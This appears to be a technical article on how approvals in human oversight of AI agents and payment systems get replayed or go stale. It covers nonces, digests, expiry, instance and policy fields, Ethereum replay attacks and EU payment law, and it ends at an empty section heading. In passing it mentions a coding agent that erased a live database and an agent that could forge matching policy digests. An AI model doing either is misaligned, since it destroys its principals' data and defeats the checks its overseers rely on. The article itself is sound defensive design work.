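# Reused and outdated approvals in human oversight: tying an approval to its subject, system instance, time and policy version

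## How an approval comes to be reused or outdated

Many automated systems need a person's agreement before they take a consequential step, such as paying an insurance claim, publishing grades or deleting a database. An approval is a recorded decision, by a person or an automated reviewer acting for one, that an action may go ahead. Approvals are now standard in AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out by calling tools such as a mail client or a payment service. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts 15 agent systems in production use that ask for approval while they run, most of them before an individual command or call.

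The system usually acts some time after the person decides, perhaps a second or perhaps days later, and relies on a record of the approval. This can go wrong in two ways. In replay, the system uses the approval again, or uses it for a case other than the one the person had in mind. In staleness, the approval was good when the person gave it, but its grounds have since changed or it has expired. In both cases the log contains a real approval, but nobody approved the action the system took.

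### From request to effect

*Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, gives the example of an agent that needs approval to publish a make-up quiz for one student. The agent prepares a request that names the course, the quiz, the student, and the opening and closing times. The request also lists the preconditions that the student has made no attempts and that the quiz is not yet public. An instructor reviews the request and decides whether to approve it, and the system stores the decision. Later the executor, the component that carries out the action, makes a final check of the approval and then publishes the quiz.

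Storage is the easiest of these steps to overlook. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a framework for personal AI agents in which the runtime pauses when an agent reaches a tool that needs consent. The runtime saves the pending call (the tool's name, the proposed arguments and the reason for the call) and sends the user a request. It has to keep the session intact however long the user takes to answer, because the user may be asleep. During that delay, circumstances can change so that the saved call is no longer appropriate.

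Check time is the moment of review, and use time is the later moment when the action takes effect. Programmers have worried about the gap between them for decades, usually in cases where a program checks a property of a file and then acts as though it still holds. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) applied this idea to AI agents. They examined 66 office, banking and travel tasks that each needed at least two tool calls, and hand-labelled 56 as having an early step that reads something a later step assumes is unchanged. These 56 tasks could be affected by the gap, but it causes harm only if something changes in between. The sample also excluded one-step tasks.

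Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured how often approvals become outdated before use in five simulated systems that adjust themselves as they run, including a sensor network and a job dispatcher. They held each proposed action fixed and applied the same rule to it at check time and again at use time, eight control steps later. Depending on the system, 3.4 to 24.7 percent of the actions that passed the first check failed the second. Control steps may differ in length between simulators, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often a manager's approvals become outdated. They do show that even a correct approval can be outdated by the time the action is carried out.

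Shraga and colleagues also count an approval's age from when somebody observed the facts, not from the verdict. This seems right, but it is easy to get wrong. If a reviewer spends an hour on a snapshot taken at nine o'clock, the resulting approval is already an hour old at ten.

### Four different failures

Four failures can arise between review and effect:

- The same approval used twice: a customer confirms one transfer of $500, the acknowledgement gets lost, and the agent sends the money again.
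- An approval used for another case: a manager approves a refund to one customer, and the system accepts that approval for a refund to somebody else.
- An action changed after review: an instructor approves the release of 120 grades, and one score changes before the system publishes them.
- An approval overtaken by events: an agent approves an insurance claim at $4,800, and before payment a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200.

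*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the insurance claim example, in which the agent may approve payouts below $5,000 without senior review. If the system uses an old approval for $4,800 to pay $7,200, the action has changed since review, and comparing the two amounts will reveal the discrepancy. If the facts behind the approval have changed but the system still pays $4,800, the payment matches the approval and passes a check against the limit, even though someone else may now be entitled to decide. A system can detect this only if it kept some record of what the decision was based on.

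Rules, like facts, can change after an approval. If the insurer lowered its limit to $4,000 between approval and payment, the claim and the payment would be the same, but the approval would belong to a policy version (an exact edition of the rules) that no longer applied. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) proposes a form of contract for supervising high-risk agents that requires a new check of whether a component may do a task whenever the policy version changes, after a retry, or after a switch to another component.

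An approval can be reused without an attacker. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that requests a transfer but receives no acknowledgement. The agent cannot tell whether the transfer failed or only the reply was lost, so it is sensible to try again. Xu and colleagues ran three families of language model through 282 high-risk actions with four kinds of uncertain outcome, 10,152 runs in all, and found that the agents frequently made a second call equivalent to the first. Delegating a task, running several workers at once and resuming after a crash can also produce duplicate calls.

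Ordinary updates can make an approval outdated just as deliberate manipulation can. Bhadane and colleagues describe an application for commercial property insurance in which a senior underwriter reviews three exceptions to the guidelines and properly approves the policy. An inspector then reports a fourth exception, which the approval did not cover, though neither person did anything wrong. Shraga and colleagues excluded deliberate manipulation from their study and still found that approvals expired.

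Attackers can exploit the same gaps, so a design must account for them. But a system cannot distinguish acceptable repetitions from harmful ones by intent, and the right response depends on the failure. A request repeated after a timeout should usually return the result of the first request. If circumstances have changed since an approval was given, it should go back to a reviewer. Refusing both with the same error message would prevent the damage but would not tell the agent what to do next.

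### Nonces, timestamps, digests and signatures

Engineers have a small stock of devices for these problems, and most of them are simple.

A nonce is a value used only once. The system puts a new nonce in each approval and marks it as used when the approval is acted on, so it can detect any attempt to use the same approval again. In a live exchange, a nonce can also serve as a challenge. One party sends a number it has never sent before, and a reply that depends on that number cannot be older than the challenge.

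A timestamp records when somebody made a message, and an expiry sets the time after which nobody should accept it. Both need clocks that roughly agree. They also work well with a record of past messages. As *Replay Prevention in Authentication Systems* explains, a server can keep every message it receives and discard duplicates, but that record would grow forever. If the server also rejects messages with old timestamps, it can safely delete the old entries.

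A digest is a short value computed from data, and it changes if the data change. An approval that contains the digest of a request therefore covers the exact request the reviewer saw. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. A signature on an approval shows who issued it and that nobody has altered it since.

The University of Texas at Austin slides describe a single approval record that holds the digest of the request, the approver's verified identity, the time of issue, an expiry fifteen minutes later and a nonce. Before acting, the executor confirms that the approval has not expired, that the digest of the current request matches the approved one, and that the nonce has not been used before. The nonce check detects a second use of the approval, while the digest check detects a changed score or, if the request names the customer,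 a different customer.

The record is much weaker against an approval that is outdated because the facts have changed. The expiry limits how long the facts have to change, but a lot can happen in fifteen minutes, and the digest of an unaltered request will still match even if the facts are different. The slides therefore add a separate step, in which the executor rechecks the preconditions that the student has made no attempts and the quiz is unpublished. If either has changed, the executor stops and a new request goes to the instructor.

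### What the early papers settled

Computer scientists worked out most of this long before there were AI agents to supervise. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for shared computers. One of them, complete mediation, requires a check of authority at every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder expected designers to want to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, as a system does when it stores an approval. They advised scepticism about such proposals and required the system to update remembered results whenever authority changed.

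They also left open what should happen when an owner withdraws access while somebody is using a file. They acknowledged that letting that person finish may be unacceptable, and that cutting off access at once may badly disrupt the work. The same choice arises whenever somebody revokes an approval for a half-finished task.

Three years later, Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, examined how two computers can be sure of each other's identity on a network where an intruder can copy, alter and resend messages. In one of their protocols, a computer, A, asks a trusted server for a new key to use with another computer, B, and includes a nonce in the request. The server's encrypted reply must repeat both the nonce and B's name. Needham and Schroeder explain that A might end up talking to somebody other than B if the name is missing,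 and might accept an old reply, and with it an old key, if the nonce is missing. Both are needed because the name ties the reply only to its case and the nonce only to its time.

For electronic mail, where the recipient may be away when the message arrives, the paper proposed timestamps. The recipient keeps a register of senders and timestamps, and rejects any message that is already on the register or older than a set limit. An approval that waits in a queue for hours is more like mail than a live conversation, so this less famous part of the paper may be the more useful one here.

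In the 1978 protocol, B could not tell whether a key was new. The message that delivered the key also contained A's name, but nothing to show when the server had issued the key. B did send a challenge, but encrypted it with that same key, so anyone who had obtained an old key could answer. Schroeder, Gifford and Needham, in *Authentication Revisited*, later summarized the criticism that an enemy with a compromised key and a copied message could pose as the originator of a conversation indefinitely. Denning and Sacco (1981), in *Timestamps in key distribution protocols*, proposed adding a timestamp to the message so that B can reject an old key.

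A timestamp limits a message's age but not how many times someone can use it. According to the Security Protocols Open Repository's *Denning-Sacco shared key* entry, Gavin Lowe showed in 1997 that the recipient would accept the same message twice within the permitted time. Denning and Sacco had also proposed a public-key version, in which the signed message lacked the recipient's name, so a fresh message could still be used with the wrong party. Abadi and Needham (1996) fixed this in *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols* by adding the names of both parties. They concluded more generally that a reader should be able to interpret a message from its content alone. These later findings support Needham and Schroeder's 1978 warning that protocols like theirs were "prone to extremely subtle errors".

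Encryption and signatures do not solve these problems, and *A Logic of Authentication* (Burrows, Abadi and Needham, 1989) explains why. In its logic, a message that decrypts properly under the sender's key entitles the recipient to conclude only that the sender "once said" it, whether a moment ago or last year. Under a separate rule, if P believes that X is fresh and that Q once said X, then P may believe that Q still believes X. This is the only rule in the logic that leads from what someone once said to what they believe now. A signed approval from March still verifies in June, and it verifies the tenth time it is used as well as the first. The signature proves who issued the approval, but the recipient needs separate proof that it is fresh.

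This rule has a limit, because Burrows and colleagues assume that everyone's beliefs stay the same throughout one run of the protocol. That assumption is harmless when two computers exchange messages for a second or so, but when an approval waits three days for payment, it comes close to assuming that approvals can't become outdated. A nonce can show that the reviewer's approval is new, but not that the claim is unchanged since she looked at it. For that, Saltzer and Schroeder's older advice to distrust remembered checks is the better guide.

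### What to tie an approval to

With all of these devices, the executor compares something in the approval with something in the action or in the world, and refuses to act if they differ. It therefore cannot detect a difference in anything the approval did not record. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) point out in *Approve What, Exactly?* that an approval can be reused if it names only a run, a tool or a session, and not the exact arguments of the call.

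The natural response is to record more about each approval, but people disagree about how much more. European payment rules tie a payer's authentication code to the amount and the payee. *Trust Is Not a Score* ties an approval to the versions of the context, rule, component, input and output that the reviewer had as evidence. Xu and colleagues want a lasting record of the person's confirmation and of how many actions it allows.

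An approval that records too little lets the system reuse it for things nobody agreed to, but recording more detail makes the approval easier to void. If it records too much, even correcting a typo will void it, and the reviewer will have to recheck something that has not changed in any way that matters. After enough of these requests, she may well stop reading them.

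## The fields that tie an approval to one case

Suppose an AI agent pays the bills of a small company and asks permission to send 250 euros to a supplier called Brandt Paper. Elena Novak, who manages payments, looks at the invoice and approves. The table lists what the system could store about her decision. For each field, the last column gives a reuse of the approval that would pass without the field, but that the executor can refuse by comparing the field with the payment it is about to make.

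| Field | Value in the example | Reuse it rejects, which passes if the field is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Approver and role | Elena Novak, payments approver, limit 1,000 euros | An approval from a colleague who has no say over payments |
| Person or object affected | Invoice 5518, with its digest | The same transfer against another invoice, or an edited copy of this one |
| Recipient | Brandt Paper, account ending 8830 | 250 euros to somebody else |
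| Action and arguments | One bank transfer of 250.00 euros | 2,500 euros to Brandt Paper, or a monthly standing order |
| Resource | Operating account ending 0172 | The same transfer out of the payroll account |
| System instance | Production payment agent, version 4.2 | The same request in a test copy of the system |
| Session and task | Payment run of 12 March, task 88 | An identical request from another job |
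| Issue and expiry times | 10:00 and 10:30 | A payment at 10:45 |
| Nonce | A long random number | A copy of an approval that the system has already acted on |
| Permitted uses | 1 | A second payment under an approval meant for one |
| Policy version | Supplier payment rules, version 7, with their digest | A payment under rules that Novak never applied |

Some of these fields overlap, since one digest of the whole request can cover the object, recipient, arguments and resource, as in the University of Texas at Austin slides. Checking the digest shows whether anything in the request has changed, but not what. If there is a mismatch, the executor in the slides stops and gives a reason, a snapshot of what it found and a newly prepared request, so it needs the readable values as well as the digest.

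### People and objects

Novak's name is not enough to establish her authority, which comes from her job. If she approves an action at 11:50 and moves to marketing at noon, some companies would honour the approval and others would not. The executor can apply either rule only if the record gives her role and the executor can look up whether she still holds that role. For destructive actions such as deleting data, the slides call for two people or an emergency procedure with extra logging. A record of a two-person approval needs both identities, and the executor has to check that they belong to different people.

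The role matters more when the approver is a program. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes rules for releasing software, firmware and circuit boards that AI agents have helped to make. Koch sorts reviewers into five classes of independence, from an agent that checks its own work to a separate organisation. A reviewer counts as a separate authority only if it is authenticated and cannot alter the work, the policy or the criteria. A second call to an AI model with a different prompt does not qualify. If the record contains only "approved by reviewer", an agent's check of its own work could be mistaken for a review by a separate organisation.

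The person affected and the recipient are often different people. When a clinic emails a patient's scan to a specialist, the patient is the person affected and the specialist is the recipient. The approval should name both, because otherwise the system could use it to send the specialist another patient's scan or to send this patient's scan to someone else.

Koch identifies the object of a decision by its kind, a reference and a digest, which for Novak's approval would be "invoice", "5518" and the digest of the document. People and programs use the reference to find the invoice, and the digest shows whether anyone has edited it since the approval. An approval with only the reference would still match the invoice after an edit.

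Recipients have a similar problem because a name only points to other data. "Brandt Paper" refers to whatever bank details the supplier database holds at the time, and "all enrolled students" refers to whoever is on the list. In the University of Texas at Austin slides, the executor works out the recipients again before it acts and compares them with the ones the reviewer saw. Novak's approval should therefore include the account number. Otherwise, a change to the database at 10:05 could send the money to a different account under the right name.

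### The system instance, and how Ethereum came to need one

The best-documented case of a missing instance field comes from Ethereum, a public ledger on which people transfer a digital currency called ether by signing transactions. In June 2016 somebody took about $50 million worth of ether from the DAO, a crowdfunding scheme that ran on the ledger. Most of the network adopted software that undid the theft, but a minority refused. On 20 July the ledger split into two, Ethereum and Ethereum Classic, which shared the same history up to that day. *Stick a fork in it*, by Kiffer, Levin and Mislove, explains that anyone who held 10 ether before the split now had 10 on each ledger.

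A signature on an Ethereum transaction covered six values: a nonce, two settings for the processing fee, the recipient, the amount and any attached data. None of them identified the ledger, and the format stayed the same when the ledger split in two. A transfer signed for one ledger was therefore also valid on the other if the account there held enough money.

*Navajo Indians Help Explain Ethereum / Classic Replay Attacks* (Seberino, 2016) shows a real transfer of about five ether as it appeared on both the Ethereum and Ethereum Classic ledgers. The sender, recipient, amount, fee settings and nonce were identical. Each ledger used its nonces correctly and would have rejected a second copy of a transfer it had already processed. But a nonce only has to be unique within one ledger, so neither ledger could detect that a transfer had already gone through on the other.

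Kiffer and colleagues ran computers on both networks and counted transactions that appeared on one and later on the other. The number jumped after the split and then fell, but hundreds a day still appeared on both in 2017, most of them on Ethereum first. Not all of these were thefts. Some people may have wanted a transfer to happen on both ledgers, and a signature that doesn't identify a ledger can't show whether they did.

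In October 2016, Buterin (2016) proposed adding the missing field, a chain ID, to the values that a signature covers. The proposal, *EIP-155* (Ethereum Improvement Proposal 155), uses the chain ID as a number that identifies the ledger. Ethereum's chain ID is 1, and a transaction signed with that number is not valid on a ledger that uses a different one.

However, the new field was optional, and signatures in the old form stayed valid. Ethereum Classic added its own replay protection in January 2017, but Kiffer and colleagues still found repeated transactions two months later, probably partly because people could leave the field out. Most modern clients now refuse transactions without a chain ID when they arrive over a public interface, according to Chainstack, which provides access to blockchain networks. An instance field in an approval likewise does little good if the executor accepts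 records that leave it blank.

People also sign messages for contracts, which are programs that run on the ledger. Two contracts may use messages of the same form, such as "transfer this amount from A to B", and a signed message meant for one would then also work in the other. *EIP 712*, by Bloemen, Logvinov and Evans, prevents this by including a domain separator in the signed data. The separator is a digest of fields that describe where the message is valid. Designers choose the fields that suit their application from its name and major version, the chain ID, the address of the contract that will check the signature, and an extra value to tell otherwise identical cases apart. Wallet software should refuse to sign if the chain ID does not match the active ledger.

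EIP 712 identifies the ledger and the contract but supplies no nonce, so the application must either reject a message it has seen before or make sure that acting on it twice has no further effect. Ethereum in 2016 had nonces but nothing to identify the ledger. An approval needs both a nonce and a way to identify the system it applies to.

The executor must also determine its own identity each time it uses an approval, instead of relying on a stored copy. In the audit finding Zellic's *[FIXED] EIP-712 replayable signature in case of fork*, a contract kept its original domain separator without checking whether its chain ID or address had changed. If the chain had split, signatures meant for one chain would have worked on the other. The standard code rebuilds the separator when either value changes. Zellic rated the impact high and the likelihood low, and marks the defect as fixed.

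Checking an identifier can't distinguish two systems that share it. A later Ethereum Improvement Proposal warns that a dispute could split a ledger and leave both halves with the old chain ID. Companies can create the same problem, because engineers often build a test system by copying the production one. If they copy its identifier too, approvals for one system will work in the other.

For an AI agent, the instance may include the software version. A new version might carry out the same request differently, which is a reason to record the version. But a routine update would then void every approval still waiting in the queue.

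### Tasks, times and counts

A single-use approval still needs a session or task field, because the nonce guarantees only that the approval is used at most once, not that the right job uses it. Suppose two payment runs each contain a request to send 250 euros to Brandt Paper, and Novak has seen only one of them. Without a task field, her approval will apply to whichever run uses it first, which may be the one she hasn't seen.

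*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that checks the lasting changes an agent makes to databases and online services. EffectMatch ties an approval to a particular task and to a revision of the agent's plan. Tying it to a plan revision is less common, and it is useful because the plan can change while the request stays the same. If the agent has decided since ten o'clock to return the paper it ordered, it should not still pay for it, even though the payment request is unchanged.

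Expiry times need a clock that the agent cannot set. Koch includes the clock and the service that computes digests among the components that the rest of the system has to trust. How long an approval should last depends on the kind of action.

The nonce identifies the approval, so the executor can look up how often the system has used it and refuse further uses once the count reaches the permitted number. This requires a register that survives a restart and that all the executors share. If four workers each keep their own register, a single-use approval will work four times. EffectMatch stores its register permanently. It also gives each approval one lasting identifier, so presenting the approval again does not create a new right to act.

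### Naming the policy

A record can identify the policy by a name, a version number or a digest. A name such as "supplier payment rules" lets the executor refuse an approval given under the travel expenses rules. But the name stays the same when somebody rewrites the rules, so the executor cannot use it to detect an edit.

A version number can tie an approval to one version of a policy, as long as somebody raises the number with each edit. People forget to do this, and some schemes aren't designed to change the number every time. The version in EIP 712, for instance, is the major version, so smaller revisions share a number. People can read version numbers, though, so Novak can see that version 8 came after version 7 and ask a colleague what changed.

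If the insurer from the earlier example lowers its limit, the digest of its rules changes even if nobody updates the version number. The digest also changes when somebody corrects a comma, and comparing two digests doesn't show which is newer or whether the difference matters. Koch requires an exact match with the policy digest. It seems best to store both, with the version number for people and the digest for the executor. People disagree about what should happen to an approval when the digests differ.

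Even a digest covers only the text it was computed from, and rules often depend on data kept elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a company that approves payment of an invoice and then blocks the vendor. If the rule is "do not pay blocked vendors" and the list of blocked vendors is in another file, blocking the vendor doesn't change the rule's digest. EffectMatch can still refuse the payment because it also ties the approval to the state of the task when the approver decided, and blocking the vendor changes that state.

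### What published designs record

Designs differ in which fields they tie an approval to. EffectMatch ties an approval to its source, the task, the task state, the plan revision, the policy, the particular request, an expiry and the adapter, which is the component that turns an approved change into commands for a database or outside service. *Approval Laundering* (2026) proposes a token that covers the principal, agent, session, tool, digest of the arguments, scope and expiry, but not the policy version.

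Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, sets out requirements for software that intercepts an agent's actions before they happen. Under AARM, every action must produce a signed receipt with these contents:

- the tool, operation, parameters and time;
- the session and the context the system had accumulated when it decided;
- the decision, the policy that matched and the reason;
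- the approver's identity, decision and time, if there was an approval;
- the reason for any deferral, and how and when it ended;
- the outcome, including any error.

The receipt must also identify who is acting, in more detail than the other designs do. It names the person the agent works for, the service account, the specific agent instance, and the role and privileges that applied at the time. The system must check these identities against trusted sources, including whether any have been revoked, and preserve them if the action waits or passes to another agent.

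AARM specifies much less about the approval itself. It does not require an expiry, a nonce, a number of uses or a policy digest, and a receipt could meet the requirement to state the matching policy by giving only the policy's name. AARM does require time limits on approval requests, but these limit how long an action waits for an answer, not how long the answer remains valid.

This may be enough for a system that pauses one call and releases that same call when the approver agrees, because the approval never exists apart from the call. A system that stores approvals and looks them up later needs more. Errico designed the receipts largely for investigators, who could use them to discover that two payments relied on one decision, but the executor needs that information before the second payment.

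Outside investigators may have less evidence. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes and found none that produces an approval record a third party can verify.

### Five attempts to reuse one approval

Novak's approval has all the fields in the table. The agent presents it in five situations, each considered as though the others had not happened.

At 10:08 the agent tries to send the 250 euros to Brandt Packaging, account ending 4416. The executor refuses because the recipient account doesn't match the one in the record. The amount, the paying account and the time are correct, so the executor would have allowed the payment if the record had contained only "250 euros from the operating account".

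In the second attempt, engineers copy the production database at 10:05, including approvals that are still waiting, and somebody runs the payment job in the copy at 10:10. The invoice, the recipient and the policy all match. The nonce also looks unused, because the test system has its own register, which shows no payment. The executor rejects the approval because the record names the production system and the executor is running in the test system. Without that check, the payment could have gone through if the test system had working bank credentials. The University of Texas at Austin slides discuss a coding agent that erased a live database in July 2025, and they list a credential that reached both the development and production systems as one of the causes. It would be worse if a tester clicked "approve" on what looked like dummy data and the production system accepted the approval.

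At 10:45 the agent presents the approval to the right system for the right payment. The executor compares the expiry time with its clock and rejects the approval because it expired at 10:30.

In the fourth attempt, the payment goes through at 10:20, but the bank's confirmation never arrives, so the agent tries again at 10:22. This request is the hardest to tell from a valid one, because every payment detail is correct and the approval has eight minutes left. The executor looks up the nonce, finds that its one permitted use is spent, and returns whatever the system has recorded about the first payment instead of paying again.

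Finally, at 10:12 the company replaces version 7 of its payment rules with version 8, which requires a second approver for any supplier added this year. The agent presents the approval at 10:15, and the executor refuses because the policy digests differ. If Brandt Paper has been a supplier for a decade, version 8 would have allowed the payment too, but the executor cannot determine this from the digests.

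As with the revised estimate for the insurance claim, these fields would not reveal a change in the facts. If the warehouse tells Novak at 10:12 that the paper never arrived, a payment at 10:15 still matches the record, which does not include delivery status.

### The final checks, in order

Koch lists six things that a system should recheck immediately before an action takes effect. For Novak's approval they would work as follows.

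1. The executor computes the digest of invoice 5518 as it now stands and compares it with the one in the record.
2. It compares the digest of the payment rules now in force with the approved one.
3. It looks up whether Novak may still approve payments and whether she has withdrawn this approval. The expiry time belongs here too, although Koch does not list it separately.
4. It confirms that the approval is unused and marks it as used.
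5. It checks that the action and the resource are within the approval's scope. This is the place to compare the recipient, the amount, the paying account and the system instance.
6. It applies what Koch calls a dispatch guard, a last condition on sending the request. For a payment this might be that the account will not go overdrawn.

Koch wants the system to perform all six as one atomic operation, meaning that they succeed or fail together and nothing can happen in between, so their order would not matter. Many systems will run them one after another, though, and then the fourth check comes too early. A request with the wrong recipient would use up Novak's approval at step four before the executor refused the request at step five, and the correct payment would then fail too. A buggy agent could waste a whole morning's approvals this way. It is safer to run the read-only checks first and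 mark the approval as used just before sending the request. The University of Texas at Austin code follows this order, and EffectMatch also rejects outdated and expired approvals before it claims them.

Some time may pass between claiming the approval and changing the database, so the first checks may be out of date. EffectMatch therefore rechecks the state, the authority and the adapter's identity immediately before the change becomes permanent, which adds a little time.

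The executor also needs a trustworthy source for the values it compares. If the agent supplies both the approval and the "current" policy digest, it can make them match. Koch therefore treats the agent's references to policies and approvals as unproven claims, and has the system obtain the accepted subject, policy, action and resources from a source the agent cannot write to.

The evidence for the full list is limited. Koch presents a design and tests showing that software can apply its rules consistently, but no results from production. Zhang and colleagues went a little further, running six tests of 20 runs each. In each test they removed one of EffectMatch's mechanisms and introduced a fault, and each time the expected failure appeared. This is good evidence that the mechanisms have an effect, but the tests don't measure how often such faults arise in ordinary use.

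### Why checking and marking must be one step

Suppose the executor reads the register to see whether Novak's approval is unused, then writes "used" in a second operation. Two workers pick up the same payment, perhaps because one seemed to have stalled. Both read "unused" before either writes "used". Each then writes "used" and sends 250 euros, and the register shows nothing wrong afterwards.

Making the steps faster would make this rarer but wouldn't prevent it. The solution is to combine them into a single database instruction that changes the entry from "unused" to "used" and reports whether the change happened. The database handles such instructions one at a time for any given entry, so only the first worker's instruction changes it. That worker goes on to pay, and the other stops because its instruction changed nothing. An approval with several permitted uses needs the same treatment,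 because if three uses remain and two workers both read "three" and write "two", they make two payments but the register counts only one.

The executor must also mark the approval as used before it pays. If it paid first and crashed before marking the approval, the approval would still look unused after a restart and the company could pay twice. EffectMatch marks the approval as used before any step that has an effect, so it stays used after a crash. The drawback is that if the executor crashes between marking and paying, the approval is used up but nobody is paid. Somebody then has to find out what happened and perhaps ask Novak again. For a bank transfer, a missed payment is clearly better than a double payment, but for an urgent and harmless action, such as sending a reminder, repeating the action may be better than missing it.

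When the action is a change to its own database, EffectMatch can lock the relevant tables, inspect the result and commit it only if everything still matches. The executor cannot include an outside service such as the bank in this single step, because the request leaves the system and the reply may never arrive. Where it can, EffectMatch sends the service an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeated request and avoid performing it twice. If it still cannot establish what happened, it records the outcome as uncertain and holds back any work that depends on the payment.

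## What the law ties an approval to: payments and biometric identification

Lawmakers also have to decide what an approval is tied to, and two European laws differ widely on this. Payment law ties a customer's approval to one payment, with its exact amount and recipient. The EU AI Act (2024), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has a rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by searching a database for a face caught on camera. Two people must confirm the system's identification, but the rule does not limit how many actions can then be based on their confirmation.

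### One code for one payment

The payment rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018). When a customer pays online, the bank must normally apply strong customer authentication, which means she proves her identity with at least two of three kinds of evidence: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as a phone; and something she is, such as a fingerprint. This produces an authentication code.

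Proof of identity doesn't show what the customer agreed to. For remote payments the regulation therefore also requires dynamic linking, which ties the code to the payment. If Elena Novak paid Brandt Paper's 250 euros through her company's online bank, it would work like this:

1. The bank shows Novak the amount and the payee.
2. She authenticates, which produces a code specific to 250 euros and Brandt Paper.
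3. The bank checks that the code corresponds to the amount and payee she agreed to. Any change to either one invalidates it.
4. The bank accepts the code once and never again.

The Commission lets a bank use one-time passwords, digital signatures or another cryptographic method, as long as nobody can forge a code or work out a new one from an old one. The bank must also protect the information on the customer's screen. If the screen showed 250 euros while the bank received a request for 2,500, the code could match the request even though Novak had approved only 250.

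The code covers much less than the approval record in Novak's own company. It need not identify the invoice, the payment run or the company's payment rules. The articles on the code also set no expiry for it, so a bank that lets payment codes wait must decide for itself how long they stay valid. The five-minute limit in those articles applies to a customer who has logged in to her account and then does nothing.

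Even the term "payee" needs defining. *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, a question submitted to the European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, concerns whether a meaningful part of the payee's identifier would be enough. Using part of an account number would give customers less to type into a card reader, but the authentication code would then also match any other account that shares that part.

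Dynamic linking can't help a customer who enters the wrong account number. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check that the payee's name matches the account before sending a transfer in euros, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026).

### Where payment law accepts a broader approval

A separate code for every payment would be tiresome for rent or a payroll of 300 people, and impossible for a hotel bill whose total is not yet known. The regulation therefore allows several broader arrangements.

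| Arrangement | What stays fixed | What can vary without a new authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Batch of payments | The total and the list of payees | Possibly the split between payees |
| Card payment with an unknown final amount | The payee and the sum blocked on the card | The final bill, up to that sum |
| Recurring payments | The payee and the amount of each payment | The number of payments and the end date |
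| Trusted payee | The payee | The amount, number and timing |
| Low-value remote payments | At most 30 euros each, with a limit on the running total or the number | The payee |

For a card payment, the code is specific to the sum that the customer agrees to have blocked. The regulation's preamble calls this sum the maximum the customer has consented to, so an approval for 400 euros covers a hotel bill of 310 euros, but a bill of 450 euros would presumably need a new approval.

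For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and the specified payees, but the article doesn't mention the amount each payee gets. Suppose Novak approves a batch that pays 900 euros to one supplier and 100 to another, and a software fault then swaps the two amounts. Read literally, the batch rule would still treat the original code as valid because the total and the payees haven't changed, although the regulation's general duty to protect the integrity of amounts may well forbid the swap. This is an inference from the wording. A designer can avoid the doubt by computing the code from every line of the batch.

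Banks worried about linking a code to many payees, and one question to the European Banking Authority asks how to do this for a batch file that may contain thousands of different account numbers. This isn't technically difficult, since a single digest can cover a file of any length, but Novak can't read thousands of account numbers. Another question, the European Banking Authority's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, asks whether the payer must be made aware of every payee in the batch. A digest can tie an approval to far more than the approver has looked at, and then it proves only that the file hasn't changed since she approved it.

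The trusted-payee rule is the broadest. A customer must authenticate to create or change her list of trusted payees, and the bank may then skip authentication for payments to anyone on it. The article sets no maximum amount, so if Brandt Paper were on the list, a payment of 25,000 euros could go through without a new code. Novak would still have to initiate the payment, because the exemption removes the need to prove her identity but not the need for her consent. The bank may still ask for a code.

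Banks may also skip authentication for payments they judge to be low-risk. They must check each payment as it happens for abnormal spending, malware, a known fraud scenario or an unusual location. A bank's fraud rate must also stay at or below a reference rate for that type and size of payment. If it exceeds that rate for two quarters in a row, the bank must stop using the exemption for such payments until its fraud rate has been back within the limit for a quarter. This is an unusual way to control broad approvals because it depends on their outcomes as well as on what each one covers.

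### The coming Payment Services Regulation

The EU is about to replace the directive behind these rules. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in April, is the compromise text of the new Payment Services Regulation. It keeps dynamic linking to a specific amount and payee, but lets banks use other measures "of identical effect" for some payments made by holding a phone to a shop's terminal.

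The larger change concerns recurring transfers. The 2018 rule covers a series only if every payment has the same amount, which suits rent but not electricity bills. Under the new Article 85a, a customer authenticates once to set up an agreement with the payee, and the bank makes transfers when the payee requests them, without further action by the customer. The amounts can vary in circumstances set out in the agreement. The approval is then tied to a rule for working out the amount, much as a payment mandate for an AI agent might be. Somebody has to check each request against that rule, which is harder than checking that two amounts match.

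The compromise text also requires a customer to authenticate when she raises her spending limit remotely. The Portugal Brief reports that the higher limit takes effect only after a delay, four hours by default. She can shorten the delay or switch it off, but that change also takes effect only after the current delay. Otherwise, a fraudster could get around the delay by persuading her to switch it off before raising the limit.

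A valid code also doesn't settle who bears the loss. When a fraudster poses as a customer's bank and persuades her to pay, she sees the correct amount and payee, and her code matches both. The new regulation would require the bank to refund her, under certain conditions. It treats her approval as real but obtained by deception, which no comparison of fields could detect.

None of this is law yet. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none, according to the Council voting results reported in *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). The Portugal Brief dates the adoption to 5 November. A European Parliament committee approved the text on 1 December, and a final vote is due on 14 December. Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so autumn 2028 at the earliest.

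The new Article 85 doesn't repeat the rules that a code works only once and that any change to the amount or payee invalidates it, so these rules could still change. The European Banking Authority has to draft new technical standards on authentication within a year of the law's entry into force. Those standards are unlikely to drop either rule.

### Two people to confirm an identification

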